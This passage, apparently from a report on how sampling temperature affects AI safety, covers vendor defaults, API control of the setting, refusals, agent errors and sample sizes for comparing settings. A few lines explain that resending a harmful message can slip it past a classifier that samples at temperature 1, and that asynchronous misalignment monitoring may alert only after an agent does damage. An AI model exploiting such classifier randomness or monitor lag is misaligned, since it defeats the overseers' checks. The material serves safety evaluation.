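| Qwen3 | Yes | 0.6 with reasoning on, 0.7 with it off; with reasoning on, never greedy | Greedy decoding can cause endless repetition and worse results |
| DeepSeek | Yes (default 1.0) | 0.0 for code and mathematics, 1.3 for conversation, 1.5 for creative writing | None |
| Mistral | Yes | Very low for mathematics, healthcare and classification, higher for creative work | Low values favour accuracy |

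Google and Qwen warn against low temperatures because of looping, which Pipis and colleagues found in every reasoning model they tested. Google adds that it optimised Gemini 3's reasoning for the default setting. None of the stated reasons is about harmful output, but a temperature that customers can't change still has one safety advantage. If the developer runs its safety tests at that temperature, the results describe the setting every customer gets.

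DeepSeek's advice to use a temperature of 0.0 for code is hard to reconcile with Qwen's warning. The advice dates from February 2025 or earlier, since Apidog's *The Temperature Parameter* published a copy of the same table that month. Qwen's recommendations also vary. For the newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they include a temperature of 1.0 for reasoning tasks with the reasoning mode off. PhilippeEiffel's *Inconsistent parameters recommendation* points out that two sections of that model's documentation give different settings.

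OpenAI also doesn't let customers request log-probabilities when a GPT-6 model uses reasoning, so customers can't rank completions by probability or calculate bounds on the unsafe rate as BEAVER does. They can still estimate that rate by drawing many completions and counting the unsafe ones.

### Who controls the setting

Anthropic took control of temperature from its customers in stages. In 2025, it let them set either temperature or top-p for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. In May 2026, an Anthropic API reference still listed temperatures from 0 to 1 and recommended values near 0 for analytical tasks. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many companies' models.

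Some services ignore the temperature setting without returning an error. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, for example, warns that OpenRouter will ignore any temperature sent to that model. Google Cloud also ignores the setting for Gemini 3.6 Flash. A customer who overlooks the change may believe a product runs at temperature 0 when it runs at the developer's default. Any safety test meant to compare two temperatures on such a service will run both at the default.

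An error message is more disruptive, but it exposes the problem. NeMo Guardrails, a safety tool from NVIDIA, uses a language model to check users' messages and the replies to them. It set the temperature to 0.001 to make the verdicts consistent. Pouyanpi (2025) reported in *fix(llm): filter temperature parameter for OpenAI reasoning models* that OpenAI's reasoning models rejected these requests because they accept only a temperature of 1. In January 2026, the project adopted the fix, which was to stop sending the setting to those models.

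At a temperature of 1, a check for harmful messages can give different verdicts on the same message. If it catches a harmful message 90% of the time, someone who sends the message ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. A check that uses greedy decoding would probably catch it every time.

Whoever runs an open-weight model chooses its settings. Qwen3's defaults are in a file called generation_config.json, according to NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct*. Anyone with a copy of the model can edit that file. A company that hosts a model for others can also set its own limits. Tencent Cloud, which hosts several DeepSeek models, allows any temperature from 0 to 2. The developer of an open model therefore has to test a range of settings to know how it will behave in other people's products.

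### Four uses

Lowering the default temperature makes improbable errors rarer and the most probable errors more frequent. Whether this makes a product safer depends on which kind of error matters more in that product.

For code suggestions, the main security problem is code that works but has a common flaw, such as a missing check. IOActive's results suggest that lowering the temperature hardly changes how often these flaws appear. Security instructions, a static analyser and unit tests should reduce them more. A list of approved packages also blocks package names the model invents, even after an attacker has registered them.

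Some developers would still like a lower temperature for other reasons. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, one user complains that the model makes many unrequested changes to code at 1.0. This is one person's impression, and a tool that shows every changed line for approval would let developers reject such edits at any temperature.

When newer models answer factual questions, guesses and confident errors seem to be a bigger problem than slips, so a lower temperature should do little for accuracy. Telling the model that it may answer "I don't know" should help more, as it did in Kim and colleagues' tests. Giving it reliable documents and checking each answer against them can also catch confident errors.

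In open conversation, the main danger is a harmful answer to a request that the model doesn't reliably refuse. A lower temperature can make such an answer rarer or more common, depending on the request. DeepSeek recommends a temperature of 1.3, which is unusually high, but Llama-3.1-8B kept more than 97% of its refusals even at 1.5. That is mildly reassuring, though DeepSeek's own models may behave differently.

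Conversation products benefit more from training that makes refusals probable and from a classifier that can block a harmful exchange. Anthropic runs such classifiers with Claude Fable 5.2. Customers can choose to have blocked requests go to an older Claude model. The product's unsafe rate then also depends on the older model, so a safety test has to include it.

The best argument for a low temperature comes from agents, because they carry out many actions in a row. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of choosing a damaging action at each step and otherwise chooses a safe one. Over 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of doing damage at least once. If each action is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the chance per step to about one in a million, and the chance over all 1,000 steps to 0.1%. But customers can't lower the temperature of many of the strongest models for this work.

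Low temperature can also keep an agent stuck on a failed step. Suppose the agent assigns 40% probability to the right command and 60% to a wrong one that only returns an error message. At T = 1, it has a 92% chance of getting past this step within five attempts. Under greedy decoding, it repeats the wrong command until something in the conversation changes its probabilities. If the wrong command deletes files instead, the agent deletes them on the first attempt 60% of the time at T = 1 and every time under greedy decoding.

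Restricting what an agent can do protects against both probable and improbable errors. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them at any temperature, and a deployment can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. OpenAI suggests a prompt that encourages GPT-6 Astra to work more independently but makes an exception for actions that are "clearly destructive or irreversible". A prompt is weaker protection than a missing permission, because the model may not follow it. OpenAI also monitors the model for signs of misalignment, but the monitoring doesn't delay the model's work, so an alert may arrive after the damage.

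### Shared and scattered errors

Two settings with the same unsafe rate can expose users to different risks. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same 100 questions in the same words. Greedy decoding gives everyone harmful answers to the same 30 questions, while sampling gives a harmful answer to every question 30% of the time.

| | Greedy decoding | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| People who get a harmful answer | 30,000 | about 30,000 |
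| Questions with at least one harmful answer | 30 | 100 |
| People affected per harmful question | 1,000 | about 300 |

If the harmful answers are programs with security flaws, greedy decoding may be worse than sampling. An attacker who needs at least 500 victims to make an attack worthwhile would have 30 flaws to choose from under greedy decoding and none under sampling. Sampling may also produce several different flaws for the same question, which would leave even fewer victims for each attack.

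Sampling is worse if a single harmful answer is enough to cause the harm. If the 100 questions ask for dangerous instructions, anyone who gets an answer can share it. Greedy decoding reveals 30 sets of instructions, while sampling almost certainly reveals all 100.

Errors under greedy decoding are also easier to find and correct. A reviewer who reads one answer to each question sees all 30 harmful ones, and correcting an answer protects everyone who asks that question later. Under sampling, a question that gets a safe answer during the review may get a harmful one the next day. However, users who compare their sampled answers may notice that the answers conflict.

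In practice, the contrast between greedy decoding and sampling is less sharp. Two people rarely send a model exactly the same input, because their earlier messages and files differ, so greedy decoding may give them different answers. Sampling can also give many people the same error. If a model gives a false answer a probability of 0.95, nearly everyone will see it at T = 1.

### Comparing two settings

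A company that can choose between two settings can compare them as follows:

1. Define the safety property and choose the checker before looking at any results. Have people judge some of the outputs from both settings to find out whether the checker makes more mistakes on one of them.
2. Collect prompts that resemble those the product will receive, including its usual instructions and conversation history.
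3. Confirm that the service applies the settings. If 20 requests for a random number at temperature 0 return many different numbers, it is probably ignoring them.
4. Draw new completions of every prompt under both settings, with the same truncation, length limit and safety filters as in the product. Count empty and unfinished outputs separately.
5. Calculate the change in the unsafe rate for each prompt, then report the average change and the results for the worst prompts.

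The number of outputs needed depends mostly on the size of the change that the company wants to detect. If p is the unsafe rate and d is the change, the number of independent outputs for each setting is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × p × (1 − p) / d²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the settings are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a true change of size d four times out of five. For an unsafe rate of 40% and a change of 3 percentage points, n is 7.84 × 0.48 / 0.0009, or about 4,200. Smaller changes take far more outputs:

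| Change to detect | Outputs per setting, 40% unsafe | Outputs per setting, 10% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 37,600 | 14,100 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 1,600 |
| 5 points | 1,500 | 560 |

An imperfect checker increases the required sample sizes because it makes the measured change smaller than the true one. If it flags 80% of unsafe outputs and 10% of safe ones, as in an earlier example, a true fall in the unsafe rate from 40% to 37% appears as a fall from 38% to 35.9%. Detecting this smaller change takes about 8,400 outputs per setting, twice as many as with a perfect checker.

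### Using the same prompts for both settings

The figure of 4,200 assumes that every output comes from a different, randomly chosen prompt. Using the same prompts for both settings can reduce it, because the comparison then excludes differences between dangerous and mild prompts. If the test draws m outputs per prompt under each setting, the number of prompts it needs is

N = 7.84 × (V + W/m) / d²

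V is the variance across prompts of the true change. W measures the randomness of the draws. It is the average over all prompts of a(1 − a) + b(1 − b), where a and b are a prompt's unsafe rates under the two settings.

Suppose half of the prompts have an unsafe rate of 70% and the other half 10%, for an average of 40%. If a new setting lowers both rates by 3 percentage points, V is 0 and W is 0.293. With one draw per prompt under each setting, the test needs about 2,600 prompts, and so 2,600 outputs per setting instead of 4,200.

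The saving is smaller if the new setting affects prompts differently. Suppose it lowers the unsafe rate of the dangerous half from 70% to 57% but raises that of the mild half from 10% to 17%. The average still falls by 3 points, but V is now 0.01 and W is 0.343:

| Draws per prompt and setting | Prompts needed | Outputs per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,076 | 3,076 |
| 10 | 386 | 3,860 |
| 50 | 147 | 7,350 |

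Drawing a few completions from each of many prompts measures the average more efficiently than drawing many from each of a few prompts. Even with unlimited draws, this test would need at least 88 prompts. A greedy setting needs only one draw per prompt because, apart from rounding differences, repeated draws give the same completion. But since it turns every prompt's unsafe rate into 0 or 1, the changes in that rate usually vary more between prompts, and the test may need more prompts.

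Finding the worst prompts takes more draws. If all 386 prompts in the middle row had the same unsafe rate of 40%, about five of them would still produce eight or more unsafe outputs out of ten by chance. The company should therefore draw perhaps 100 new completions for each of the prompts that look worst and report only the new results. With 100 draws, the margin of error for a single prompt is at most about 10 percentage points.

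The average also depends on how common each kind of prompt is. In the last example, the new setting looks safer because half of the test prompts are dangerous. If 90% of the product's real prompts are mild, the same setting raises the overall unsafe rate from 16% to 21%.
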